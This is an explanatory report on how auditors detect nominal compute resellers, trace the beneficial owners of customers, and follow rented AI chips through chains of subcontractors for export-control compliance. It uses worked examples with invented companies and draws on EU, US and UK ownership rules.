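An auditor can compare a reseller's margin with the risk it takes. Suppose a reseller rents 1,000 chips for a year at $2.00 an hour each and rents them out at $2.04. It pays the operator $17.52 million and keeps $350,400. If its customer stops paying for one month and the reseller still has to pay the operator, it loses $1.46 million, more than four years' margin. A sensible business would not take that risk for that margin without a guarantee or a large deposit. If the contract excuses the reseller from paying the operator when the customer doesn't pay, the small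 margin makes sense, but the reseller is then acting as a broker and should be able to show that it found the customer or negotiated the deal.

The timing of a company's changes can easily mislead an auditor. Inspur's American business changed its name soon after the United States blacklisted its parent, which was a good reason to ask questions. But new rules also create real work, as they do for Korean companies that act as local representatives. The date of the first plan for the business is therefore more useful than the date of incorporation, particularly if a bank or landlord also has a copy.

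### Would the arrangement make sense without the rule?

The auditor next describes the arrangement twice, with and without the reseller, and lists what changes. Commercial changes might include paying a higher price, getting slower access or worse support, or losing a loan. Regulatory changes might include a different headquarters, a smaller compute total or a different name on a report.

| | The company has a commercial function | The company has no commercial function |
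|---|---|---|
| Removing it changes the rule's result or the records | Real business that also has a regulatory effect | Nominal intermediary |
| Removing it changes neither | Ordinary business | Redundant, but no compliance concern |

The American rule on similar transactions helps the auditor fill in this table with facts instead of opinions. Suppose an operator rents directly to 40 customers but sends three others of the same size through a reseller, and all three have Chinese parent companies. The operator should be able to explain why it treats them differently. It may have a good reason, such as that the reseller speaks the customers' language or accepts a currency the operator doesn't. The auditor can check whether the reseller provides the same service to anyone the rule doesn't affect.

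Many companies have mixed motives. For an arrangement to count as abusive, the EU Court of Justice required the tax advantage to be its essential aim, but not its only one. An auditor of compute arrangements can usually avoid judging intentions, because whether a company is nominal depends on what it does, rather than why it was set up. The audit report can state that the auditor found no commercial function and leave questions of intent to the authorities.

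### What the auditing standard requires

Financial auditors already have a method for transactions that may not be what they seem. International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 550 covers dealings with related parties, a wider group than affiliates because it includes those with significant influence as well as control. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 550* (2025), the British edition, requires an auditor to do the following:

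- ask managers who the related parties are, and for the type and purpose of any transactions with them
- look for undisclosed relationships in bank and legal confirmations and in minutes of meetings
- treat a significant related-party transaction outside normal business as a significant risk, read the contract, and check its business rationale, terms, accounting and approval
- after finding an undisclosed related party, ask for all transactions with it, ask why the company's controls missed it, and reconsider whether there are others
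- obtain evidence for any claim in the accounts that the terms match those between independent parties

The guidance attached to these requirements fits compute resellers well. If one party dominates a company, the use of intermediaries without a clear business justification may suggest that party controls them for fraudulent purposes. The auditor may also consider a deal from the counterparty's point of view. For example, a developer may have an obvious reason to want a reseller, while a furniture importer's reason for agreeing to become one may be much less clear.

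According to the standard, an auditor can often confirm that two companies traded at the market price, but may be unable to confirm that the credit terms, contingencies and charges were also normal. A nominal reseller could pay the market rate per chip-hour under a contract that no independent operator would sign, such as one with no deposit and no liability.

ISA 550 applies to financial statement audits, which are meant to find material errors in the accounts. A reseller's accounts can be accurate even if the reseller is nominal, so a clean audit opinion does not show that it is a real business. A compliance auditor can still use the standard's procedures, but may need a contract that gives access to the same documents a financial auditor would see.

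### Two companies that look alike

Suppose an auditor visits a data center in Osaka in March 2027 and finds two unfamiliar companies in its records, Halden Leasing and Brightquay Compute (both invented for this example). Halden owns 1,000 of the data center's H100 chips and leases them to the operator. Brightquay rents another 1,000 H100s, totaling 15,832,000 TPP, from the operator and rents them to a single customer.

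Neither company has employees. Both are registered at the address of a Singapore corporate-services firm, and an employee of that firm is each company's only director. Each has one source of income and sends almost all of it onward within two days. Both were founded in December 2026, a few weeks after the US rule on remote access took effect. Both would fail the Unshell indicators, and both show the rapid onward payment that troubled the Danish tax authority.

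The auditor asks both for the same documents, and checks the answers with the bank, the operator and the customer.

| Question | Halden Leasing | Brightquay Compute |
|---|---|---|
| What does it control? | It owns the chips, and the serial numbers match | Nothing; the customer's engineers hold all access rights |
| Who loses if payments stop? | Its investors, who put in $6 million, then the bank | The operator, because the contract frees Brightquay from paying |
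| What does it earn? | Rent that covers the loan and a return for investors | $5,000 a month, however many chips it rents |
| Who gives instructions? | The operator chooses the users, and the bank must approve a sale of the chips | The customer instructs the operator directly |
| When did planning begin? | July 2026, when the bank made its offer | 12 days after the operator asked the customer about its parent |
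| What changes without it? | The bank would charge 12 percent interest instead of 9 | The operator's records would name the customer, whose parent is in Shanghai |

Halden's lack of staff is normal for a company that only holds chips as security for a loan. Removing Halden would make the loan more expensive but would not change who uses the chips. The auditor still has to trace Halden's owners, because a restricted parent could have affected the original delivery.

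Halden also shows why exempting particular structures works less well than asking what a company does. The Unshell proposal excluded securitization vehicles, which package loans or other assets for investors, but a company with one bank loan would probably not qualify. Halden would also have difficulty proving that it continuously controlled its business, since the operator runs the machines. The comparison with and without the company is much easier for Halden to pass.

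Brightquay says it provides support in Chinese. That would be a real service, so the auditor asks for the support records. Brightquay produces records of three requests in three months, all of which it forwarded to the operator without adding anything. The auditor can now report that the evidence does not support any commercial function for Brightquay, and that a restricted company appears to have indirect access to more than 12 million TPP. The evidence does not show what Brightquay's director knew.

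If Brightquay had produced 400 well-handled requests and put its own money at risk, the auditor would have had to call it a real business. The operator would still have needed a license, because the US rule counts indirect access through any reseller. The report should therefore state separately whether a company is nominal and whether someone has broken a rule.

### False alarms and when to escalate

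Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if nominal intermediaries are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 intermediaries are nominal, and that a test catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 10 percent of the real businesses. It would flag 18 nominal intermediaries and 98 real businesses.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Real business | 98 | 882 | 980 |
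| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged companies, about 16 percent, are nominal. An operator that cut off every flagged customer would lose more than five real businesses for each nominal one. Clearances are much more reliable, since only 2 of the 884 cleared companies are nominal.

A second test with the same accuracy helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Applied to the 116 flagged companies, it would leave about 16 nominal intermediaries and 10 real businesses, so 62 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. A third such test would raise this to about 94 percent, but the three tests together would miss more than 5 of the original 20 nominal intermediaries.

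Independent evidence is hard to find. Halden's three warning signs (no staff, no office and a hired director) all have the same cause. Adding more signs of the same kind would only make the auditor more confident in a mistake. Bank confirmations, the operator's access records and emails between engineers make better additional tests because different people create them for different reasons.

The first flag should therefore lead to questions and a request for documents, not an accusation. If a second, independent source supports the suspicion, the auditor has good reason to involve senior staff and lawyers and to recommend that the operator hold back additional capacity. Cutting off a customer or reporting a suspected nominal intermediary should normally wait until the company has had a chance to explain its function and has not done so convincingly. Forged documents, however, justify faster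 action, and under the November 2026 rule a supplier can't ship while a data center's missing answers remain unresolved, even if the reason is innocent.

Nobody knows how many compute intermediaries are nominal, so the 2 percent in this example could be far too high or too low. The share also depends on which companies the auditor tests, so choosing them well can improve the results as much as improving the test. If 200 of 1,000 companies in a high-risk group were nominal, the same test would correctly flag 180 of them and wrongly flag 80 real businesses.

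### Are substance tests too vague?

Critics of substance tests object that a company can't know in advance whether it will pass, and the Danish cases support them. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court before the judgment, took a much narrower view of artificial arrangements than the Court did. She would have found an arrangement fully artificial only if the company was a fictitious "letterbox" establishment (Kluwer International Tax Blog, 2018). The Court and its adviser read the same law so differently that a small reseller has reason to worry about an auditor's opinion. Business groups made a similar point about Unshell, giving the Commission examples of companies with little substance but valid commercial reasons to exist.

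A fixed test is more predictable, but anyone who knows it can arrange to pass. Unshell would have excluded any company with at least five full-time employees of its own who worked only on the activities that earned its relevant income. At an illustrative $100,000 each, five employees cost $500,000 a year. The reseller that earned $350,400 on its 1,000 chips could not afford them from its margin. But they would add less than 3 percent to the bill of a customer that was already spending almost $18 million a year on chips and wanted its name out of the records. The test would then exclude an intermediary used to hide that customer, while an honest small reseller would still have to explain itself.

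The American contracting rule is a better compromise. It uses the 30 percent figure only to determine which contractors must explain their arrangements, then bases the result on the evidence. Compute auditors could publish similar triggers, such as having a single customer, no liability for unpaid bills or no power to suspend a user, and list the documents that would resolve each concern. Companies would then know what records to keep. The final judgment would still be somewhat uncertain, but a second auditor could reduce that uncertainty by reviewing the evidence without seeing the first auditor's conclusion.

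## How are a customer's true owners traced?

An auditor traces a customer's true owners by following each chain of shareholders until it ends in a person, and by separately identifying who controls the company. Ownership entitles a person to part of a company's profits and assets. Control is the power to make its decisions, such as which customers it accepts. Often the same people have both, but a founder with 10 percent of the shares may run the company while a pension fund with 40 percent has no say in daily business.

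Checking whether a customer runs a real business can't establish who owns it. A working business such as Aivres can have a blacklisted parent, and an empty leasing company may belong to investors whom no rule restricts.

Under the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), a person can be a beneficial owner through either ownership or control. *Article 51 Identification of beneficial owners for legal entities* (2024) requires anyone applying the rule to look for control by other means "independently of and in parallel to" ownership. An auditor who finds a 30 percent shareholder therefore still has to check whether someone with no shares is giving the instructions.

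### Following the chain

The work has five steps.

1. Draw the chain of companies and people above the customer, with a dated document for every link.
2. Calculate how much of the customer each person owns indirectly.
3. Look for control through contracts, debt, directors or nominees, who hold shares or office on someone else's behalf.
4. Compare the result with records that the customer did not write.
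5. Repeat the work after a change in the owners, managers, payments or use of the compute.

The chart needs one figure for shares and another for votes, because some companies issue shares with extra votes. Suppose a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of those 10 carries ten votes while the other shares carry one each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53 percent, with 10 percent of the capital.

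The percentages at each level should also add up to 100. If the customer can't account for 30 percent of its shares, one unknown person could hold all of them and exceed the 25 percent threshold that many ownership rules use. A missing 10 percent can matter too, because a private developer filing in New York must list anyone with 5 percent. Recording exact percentages is therefore better than recording only that nobody reached 25.

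### One chain, two answers

Under the European Union's *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024), the auditor multiplies the stakes along each chain of ownership, adds the results if there are several chains, and counts anyone with 25 percent or more as a beneficial owner. Suppose that a person, A, owns 50 percent of company B, and B owns 50 percent of company C. A indirectly owns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25 percent, of C, which is just enough to qualify. This stake would have been too small under the older EU directive, which set the threshold at more than 25 percent.

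The US Treasury's 50 percent rule clearly covers indirect ownership. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, applies the rule to companies owned by blocked persons, meaning people or companies whose property Americans must freeze. If A is blocked and owns half of company B, then B counts as blocked, and if B owns half of company C, then C does too. When a company has several blocked owners, OFAC adds their stakes together, as its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) explains.

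The answers differ because multiplication estimates how much of C's value reaches A, while the 50 percent rule passes a legal status down the chain. If C pays out $1 million in profits and B passes on everything it receives, B gets $500,000 and A gets $250,000. Under the 50 percent rule, once B is blocked, its whole stake in C counts, including the half attributable to B's other owners.

The table applies both methods to other structures. It also shows the result when the auditor considers control as the EU regulation requires.

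| Structure | A's multiplied stake in C | At least 25 percent? | Beneficial owner under the EU regulation? | Covered by the US rule if A is blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A owns 50% of B; B owns 50% of C | 25% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A owns 51% of B; B owns 51% of D; D owns 51% of C | 13.3% | No | Yes, through control at each level | Yes |
| A owns 49% of B; B owns 100% of C | 49% | Yes | Yes | No |
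| A owns 60% of B; B owns 30% of C | 18% | No | Yes, because A controls B | No |
| A owns 50% of B and 10% of C; B owns 40% of C | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Multiplying ownership percentages doesn't measure control. If each company in the chain owns 51 percent of the next, A, at the top, can win every ordinary vote in the chain, but its multiplied stake falls to 13 percent after three levels and 7 percent after four. The 50 percent rule isn't affected by the number of levels, but it has a sharp cutoff. If A owns 49 percent of B, it could be entitled to almost half of C's profits without the rule covering either company.

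The 50 percent rule can also overstate an owner's power. If A owns exactly half of B and one opponent owns the other half, A can block a decision but can't make one alone. In such a joint venture, an auditor should find out who appoints the chair and whether the chair has a casting vote.

European firms have disagreed about the right method for years. In October 2022, a law firm asked the European Banking Authority, an EU agency that develops common banking rules, which of three tests applied under the old directive. If person A owns exactly half of company B, and B owns half of company C, multiplying the stakes gives A exactly 25 percent of C, which is not enough because the threshold is more than 25 percent. The "rolling" test requires more than 25 percent at every link, so A would pass. The "dominancy" test requires a company to own more than 25 percent of C and a person to own more than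 half of that company, so A would fail. The authority still lists the question as under review.

The new regulation, which applies from July 2027, mostly settles the matter by combining the methods. The European Union's *Article 54 Coexistence of ownership interest and control in the ownership structure* (2024) treats a person who controls a company with a direct ownership interest in the customer as a beneficial owner. A counts in the table because it controls B through its 60 percent holding, even though its multiplied stake in the customer is only 18 percent.

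No single calculation suits every rule, so an auditor should report A's multiplied stake, each company's status under the 50 percent rule, and who has a majority at each level. The suspended Affiliates Rule would apply the 50 percent calculation to companies on export-control lists. If it returns in January, an auditor who has reported all three results would not need to rewrite the file.

### Control without shares

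Ownership percentages don't reveal an owner who gives away shares but keeps control of the company. Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest businessmen, was the ultimate owner of a Cyprus company called Sentimare. He transferred it to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each with one of his minor children as its only beneficiary. A share calculation would then have put his stake at zero. According to OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), the agency concluded that Potanin had kept an interest and stopped the foundations' money from moving through US banks. In June 2024 the United States sanctioned Sentimare and the foundations because Potanin controlled them.

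The EU definition of control fits cases like this. *Article 53 Beneficial ownership through control* (2024) defines control as the ability to exercise significant influence and impose relevant decisions within the company, directly or indirectly, even if the person rarely uses that power.

OFAC lists signs that a transfer happened only on paper:

- a price or terms that no independent buyer and seller would have agreed
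- a buyer who is a relative or close associate, or knows little about the business
- no apparent business purpose, or a needlessly complex structure in places with little connection to the property
- continued involvement by the former owner
- a date close to the sanctions decision
- vague answers about the former owner's role

None of them is decisive, alone or in combination. OFAC also describes a sale between unrelated parties at fair market value in a competitive market as evidence that points the other way. If the owner of a compute reseller sold it to a former employee a week before the United States listed the parent company, the auditor would want to know what the employee paid, where the money came from and who has approved new customers since.

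Davis Polk, an American law firm, objects that OFAC's guidance undermines the 50 percent rule. Companies had treated that rule as a bright line, so a blocked person's control of a company did not by itself freeze the company's property. Whenever the warning signs are present, the new guidance seems to replace that line with a judgment about all the circumstances, and it gives no example of how a company could clear itself. Davis Polk also points out that wealthy people put assets in trust for their children for ordinary reasons, and that genuine sales often happen close to a sanctions decision.

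This is a fair complaint about legal certainty. According to Davis Polk, companies that OFAC penalized had relied on legal advice based on the 50 percent rule. In one recent case, OFAC penalized GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, about $216 million, partly for failing to comply with a subpoena. But according to OFAC, GVA managed a sanctioned oligarch's investment through his nephew, knowing that the nephew was acting for him. Advice about ownership percentages doesn't help a firm much if it knows whose instructions it is following. An auditor is also in an easier position than a company facing a penalty, because a warning sign only has to justify asking another question.

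The first place to look for control of a compute company is its contracts. A shareholders' agreement may give a minority investor the right to appoint most directors, and a service contract may let one customer veto all the others. Loans need more care because some approval rights only protect the lender's security, such as the right of Halden's bank to approve the sale of the chips. But a lender that also decides who may use the chips has taken over part of the business, whatever the agreement calls the arrangement.

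The list of directors can be a poor guide to who controls a company, as Alice Huang's role at Megaspeed showed. Emails, bank mandates and approvals show who kept making decisions after a resignation. If a director or shareholder is a nominee, which is lawful in many countries, the auditor should ask for the agreement behind the appointment and find out who can replace the nominee without the nominee's consent.

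### Checking the chain against other records

A customer's ownership chart and its register entry count as one source, because the customer supplied both. Tracing payments is a better check. In the 50–50 chain, a $1 million dividend from C should appear as $500,000 in B's bank statements. If B then sends $480,000 to a company that isn't on the chart, that company may be the real owner or a creditor, and the auditor needs the contract to find out which. Records of who originally paid for the shares are just as useful, particularly for a new company that has never paid a dividend.

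A reference from the customer's bank may show only that the bank verified the identities of the people the customer named as its owners. US banks must identify everyone who owns 25 percent or more of a company, directly or indirectly, and one person with significant responsibility for running it, and must verify who those people are. But the National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* explains that verifying a person's identity is different from establishing that the person owns the company. Banks may rely on the customer's word for ownership unless they know of facts that reasonably cast doubt on it.

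On November 17, 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed changes to these bank rules. In February, FinCEN had already granted banks relief from repeating the ownership check at every new account. They must still check when a company opens its first account, when facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and when their own risk procedures call for it. The proposal would make this relief permanent. It would also let banks obtain ownership data from third parties, although the customer would still have to certify the data, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). For later updates, a bank could rely on the original certification if a customer's representative confirmed, even orally, that it was still correct and the bank knew of no reason to doubt it.

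Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) notes that the proposal is not yet in force and that comments are due by January 19, 2027. The proposal covers banks, securities brokers and similar firms, and places no duty on compute providers. Checking ownership on its three occasions would still be a sensible minimum for compute providers. They can also check after events that a bank wouldn't see, such as a large increase in capacity, a new company paying the bills or log-ins from another country.

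### What the ownership registers contain

The United States no longer collects ownership information from its own companies. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on August 11 that the exemption introduced in March 2025 was permanent, and that FinCEN would delete the data it already held about US persons. The reporting duty came from the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021 to make anonymous companies harder to use.

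Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report their owners, and only those owners who are not US persons. FinCEN estimates that there are about 28,000 such companies, of which roughly 13,000 had filed by the end of 2025, according to Fox Rothschild's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. Bloomberg Law's *New Treasury Beneficial Ownership Rule Defangs Transparency Law* (2025) reported that the original rule would have covered about 32 million companies, so fewer than one in a thousand of those still have to file.

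The remaining reporting duty depends on where a company was formed, which a nominal intermediary can choose. When the exemption first appeared, Bloomberg Law noted that a foreign company could do its American business through a US subsidiary, as most already did, and have nothing to report. A compute reseller formed in California with a parent in Shenzhen would therefore be exempt.

A group of state attorneys general has sued to overturn FinCEN's beneficial ownership reporting rule and asked the court to halt the deletion of records in the meantime. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting them. If the states win, the duty to report could be restored, but any deleted records would have to be collected again.

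FinCEN's database was never open to the public, so these numbers overstate what a private auditor has lost. Investigators have lost more, because they could have compared an auditor's findings with the company's own filing.

European registers contain more, but access to them is restricted. Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) describes the regulation as a "single rulebook" for firms with anti-money-laundering duties, such as banks. A companion directive governs the registers. The EU Court of Justice ended general public access in 2022 on privacy grounds, and the directive now gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists who investigate money laundering. A company about to do business with the customer may also qualify if it wants to rule out a link to money laundering. A compute provider could apply on this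 basis, but its case would be weaker if it only wanted to know where the customer's parent has its headquarters.

Anyone can search Britain's register for free. It lists people who hold more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, and those who control it in other ways. A holding through another company normally counts only if the person has a majority stake in that company, so someone who owns exactly half of a company that owns the customer would usually not appear in the customer's entry.

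In November 2025 Companies House, which keeps the British company register, began requiring directors and controlling owners to verify their identity, with a year's transition for existing ones. This makes it harder to register an invented person or use a stranger's name. It doesn't show that the verified person really owns the shares, and a bank's checks leave the same gap.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
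|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Foreign-formed companies registered in a US state | Companies formed in member states, and some foreign ones | UK companies |
| Ownership threshold | 25 percent or more | 25 percent or more under the new regulation | More than 25 percent |
| Who can search | Authorities, and banks in some cases | Authorities, firms with anti-money-laundering duties, people with a legitimate interest | Anyone |
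| Main limit for an auditor | Nothing on companies formed in the US | Access depends on the auditor's purpose | A verified identity doesn't prove ownership |

An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing about a domestic company in the United States from an empty search result. In Britain, an empty result may simply mean that the company has five shareholders with 20 percent each, which the auditor can check by asking for the shareholder list.

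### What happened when researchers asked for anonymous companies

The best-known evidence on ownership checks comes from field experiments by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company, they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 company formation firms in 182 countries. International standards call for such firms to establish who really owns a company.

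The researchers randomly chose which version of the email each firm received, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. Some senders appeared to come from a low-risk country, while others had a profile that suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and others offered extra money for confidentiality.

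Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity document. Firms in well-known tax havens were more careful than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules did not make firms more likely to follow them, but offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

An applicant who wants to stay anonymous needs only one careless firm. If 48 percent of replies are inadequate and firms behave independently, the chance that five replies would all ask for proper identification is 0.52^5, or about 4 percent. The number of firms an applicant can try therefore matters more than how the average firm behaves.

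The experiment measured only replies to emails. Some firms that asked for no identification at first would probably have required a passport before registering a company, so the true failure rate may have been lower. The emails are also more than a decade old, and several countries have tightened their rules since. But a later experiment by the same researchers, which also tested banks, again suggested that firms respond only weakly to signs of risk.

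Ownership registers have also contained errors. When the campaign group Global Witness analyzed the British register in 2018, it found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two. Most of these were probably typing errors, but they show that nobody was checking the dates. Thousands of companies had also named a foreign company where the law generally called for a person. A computer can find mistakes like these from the register alone, but it can't detect an adult with a plausible name who holds the shares for someone else, so researchers' error counts are only a minimum.

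### Would know-your-customer checks work for compute?

In 2023, before the American ownership register opened, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government set a compute threshold at roughly the level of the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4. A compute provider would have to identify any customer above the threshold, along with its directors and senior managers, and collect its founding documents and tax number. For each beneficial owner, the provider would record a full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document.

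The provider would check these details against government registers and ask for a general description of what the compute was for. It would then watch for changes, such as a contract that grew beyond the stated project or usage that looked like training when the customer had said it would run a finished model. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would cut off access.

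Providers would have to report some customers to the government. The proposed grounds include being on a sanctions or export-control list, having strong ties to a country of concern, sending or receiving large amounts of data to or from such a country, and having unclear sources of funding. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. Providers that deliberately ignored it would face penalties, and whistleblowers might receive rewards.

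A customer probably has a completed ownership form from its bank, but under the banking rules the bank may never have tested whether the people named on it own the company. This weakens Egan and Heim's expectation that identity checks would be fairly easy because customers would already have given their banks the same information. If the compute provider accepts the form because the bank did, both firms will have relied on a single statement by the customer.

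They also recognized that shell companies could hide a customer's ultimate owners, and hoped that the American reporting requirement due to start in January 2024 would reduce the risk. That requirement no longer covers companies formed in the United States. A provider can still ask these customers who owns them, but it can't rely on their having told the government under threat of penalty. A customer may risk little more than its contract by lying to a cloud company, whereas it would risk prosecution by lying to FinCEN.

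Findley, Nielson and Sharman's results are a warning for this kind of scheme, which also relies on private firms to question paying customers. The effect of extra money is especially worrying because a firm that forms companies might earn a few hundred dollars from an applicant, whereas a customer renting 1,000 chips at $2 an hour pays a compute provider more than $17 million a year. Reminders of the rules made no difference to the firms in the experiment, so guidance for compute providers is unlikely to be enough without penalties. The early years of American bank reporting also suggest this.

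Still, renting thousands of chips is very different from buying a shell company by email. Egan and Heim point out that contracts of this size usually involve a sales team, and that the provider already has reason to check whether it will get paid. Over the months that follow, the provider sees payments, log-ins and usage, and can end access at any time. A firm that has sold a shell company has no comparable control over what the buyer does next. These differences could make compute providers much better at identifying a customer's true owners, although nobody appears to have tested this.

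The small number of customers was another advantage in 2023, when Egan and Heim expected the threshold to cover only a handful of models. That narrow coverage was meant to spare the industry costs like those of financial compliance, which they put at $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022. But the November 2026 export rule applies to as few as 758 H100s, and suppliers expect data centers to know who owns customers much smaller than the largest developers. If compute providers had to run more checks with less at stake in each, they would be closer to the conditions in which the company-formation firms performed badly.

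When providers check customers separately, a dishonest customer also gets several chances to pass. Suppose each of ten providers would detect a false owner nine times out of ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one accepts the customer is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Egan and Heim would let providers share information about suspected evasion, which could lower this figure a great deal. They note, however, that US competition law may restrict such sharing between rivals.

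The proposal is strongest where it relies on what the provider can observe directly. A provider can see that the engineers who log in work for a company missing from the ownership chart, or that an unrelated firm pays every invoice, neither of which a register would show. The proposal is weakest at verifying owners. Providers could improve this by asking for a document behind every link in the ownership chain and refusing large contracts when a chain does not end in identifiable people.

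Egan and Heim also suggest that a government team could investigate and spot-check customers, since few companies would rent compute on this scale. A regulator could adapt the experiment to check providers too. It could set up a few test companies with known owners, have them apply for large amounts of compute, and count how many providers ask for the missing ownership link. This would cost little compared with one such contract and would produce the first direct measurement of how well compute providers identify their customers.

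## How can an audit follow computing through resellers and subcontractors?

An audit can follow computing through a chain of companies by mapping every contract from the hardware's owner to its final user, then checking whether the machines, payments and usage match the contracts at each link. Tracing shareholders is not enough, because a company can pass its computing time to a firm with different owners.

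In a hypothetical chain, a leasing company owns 250 servers with eight H100 chips each and leases them to a data-center operator. The operator rents 1,600 of the 2,000 chips to a reseller called Marlow. Marlow rents 600 to a drug developer and 1,000 to another reseller, Fenwick, whose only known customer is an animation studio.

### Mapping the contracts

The auditor starts with the hardware because a customer list can omit customers, whereas every chip in the building must be rented out, idle or in use by the company that holds it. For each contract, the auditor records the parties, the type and number of chips, the dates, the price, and whether the customer may rent the capacity to others. Framework agreements often leave quantities to later order forms, so the auditor needs those forms too.

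The number of chips each company receives should equal the number it passes on plus any it keeps. Marlow's figures balance, since 600 and 1,000 make 1,600. Fenwick's contract with the studio covers only 200 of its 1,000 chips, which leaves 800 without a user on the map. Those 800 have 12,665,600 aggregate TPP, enough to require a US license if they all serve one restricted company. So far the gap is only a reason to ask Fenwick about the chips, since it may have failed to sell the capacity.

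A long chain isn't suspicious in itself. The European Central Bank's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) found an average of four subcontractors per outsourcing contract at the end of 2023 among the euro area's largest banks, which the ECB supervises. A chain can also continue outside a bank's group. In 52 percent of the banks' contracts with companies in their own group, that company had passed work on to an outside provider.

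### Do audit rights reach the end of the chain?

A contract normally binds only the companies that sign it. The operator can demand records from Marlow, but it cannot demand them from Fenwick unless Marlow obtained that right for it. The auditor therefore checks whether each contract gives the right to inspect records and premises, obtain information about users, and receive advance notice of new subcontractors or customers.

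EU financial law has the most detailed model for these clauses. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage their technology suppliers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025), in force since July 2025, a firm may let a provider subcontract an important service only on certain conditions:

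- The provider can identify every subcontractor that supports the service and tell the firm about it.
- Each subcontractor gives the firm and its supervisors the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the provider does.
- The provider announces material changes in advance, and waits until the firm has approved them or the notice period has ended without an objection.
- The firm can end the contract if the provider goes ahead anyway, or subcontracts something that the contract did not allow.

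Subcontractors in the same corporate group count too. The firm may use its provider's assessment of a subcontractor, but it remains responsible if the assessment is wrong.

An audit right reaches the last subcontractor in a chain only if every contract along the way includes it. If a chain has four subcontractors and each contract has an independent 90 percent chance of including the right, all four include it only about 66 percent of the time. Even among banks with a legal duty to obtain these clauses, some lag behind in renegotiating contracts with their providers, according to *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* (Tuominen, 2026). An old contract without an audit clause is therefore weak evidence that a reseller exists mainly to satisfy compliance rules. A reseller's refusal to add the clause at renewal deserves more attention.

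The auditor should also use the rights, for example by picking ten servers and a date, asking the operator who was using them, and then putting the same question to each company down the chain. If Fenwick needs the studio's permission to answer, or can only repeat what someone else tells it, it may be a nominal link. A small, honest reseller might also have to ask its customer, but it should know whom to ask.

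### Choosing which links to test

Few audits can test every contract in full, so the auditor gives priority to links in the supply chain where the quantities of computing don't balance, where audit rights stop, where a different user would change which rule applies, or where a company shows signs of having little business of its own. The auditor also selects a few links at random, because a company that can predict the selection can prepare only the files for those links.

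Auditors should trace servers to their users and users' invoices back to servers. The first test can reveal machines that someone uses without a declared contract, and the second can reveal a reseller that bills for machines it never had. An auditor who checked only the studio's invoices would find 200 real chips behind them and miss the other 800.

### Matching the records

The auditor now compares records that different companies made for different reasons.

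| Records compared | Mismatch that suggests a nominal link | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders and serial numbers in the racks | The buyer named this site, but the servers never arrived | The supplier replaced faulty servers |
| Serial numbers and leases | The lessor can't identify its servers, or two leases list the same ones | The lease describes servers only by type |
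| Leases and rental invoices | A reseller rents far more capacity than it bills to customers | It has unsold capacity |
| Invoices and payments | A company outside the contract pays the bill | A parent company pays for its whole group |
| Invoices and usage logs | Chips run for hours that nobody bought, or another firm's staff log in | Free trials or outside engineers |
| Usage logs and power use | Servers listed as idle draw nearly full power | The operator was testing them |

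Several of these comparisons lead to the same conclusion about Fenwick. In a 30-day month, its 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours. It bills the studio for 144,000, so 576,000 have no customer. If those hours were simply unsold, most of the machines would be idle.

An auditor can test that explanation against the power records. Suppose a server draws 8 kilowatts when busy and 2 when idle. If only the studio's 25 servers were busy, Fenwick's 125 servers would draw 25 × 8 + 100 × 2 = 400 kilowatts. The operator's meters show an average of 970, which is what 120 busy servers and 5 idle ones would draw.

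The payments don't match either. Fenwick owes Marlow $1.44 million for the month at $2.00 an hour, but the studio owes Fenwick only $316,800 at $2.20 an hour. Fenwick's bank statements show that it paid Marlow in full after receiving $1.15 million from a Hong Kong trading company that isn't named in any of the contracts.

The auditor can now report that someone outside the contract map probably uses most of Fenwick's capacity and that the trading company probably pays for it. The records don't show whether the trading company is also the user. To find the user, the auditor would next ask the operator which accounts logged in to those servers and from where. Estimating how many operations the unknown user performed requires a separate calculation.

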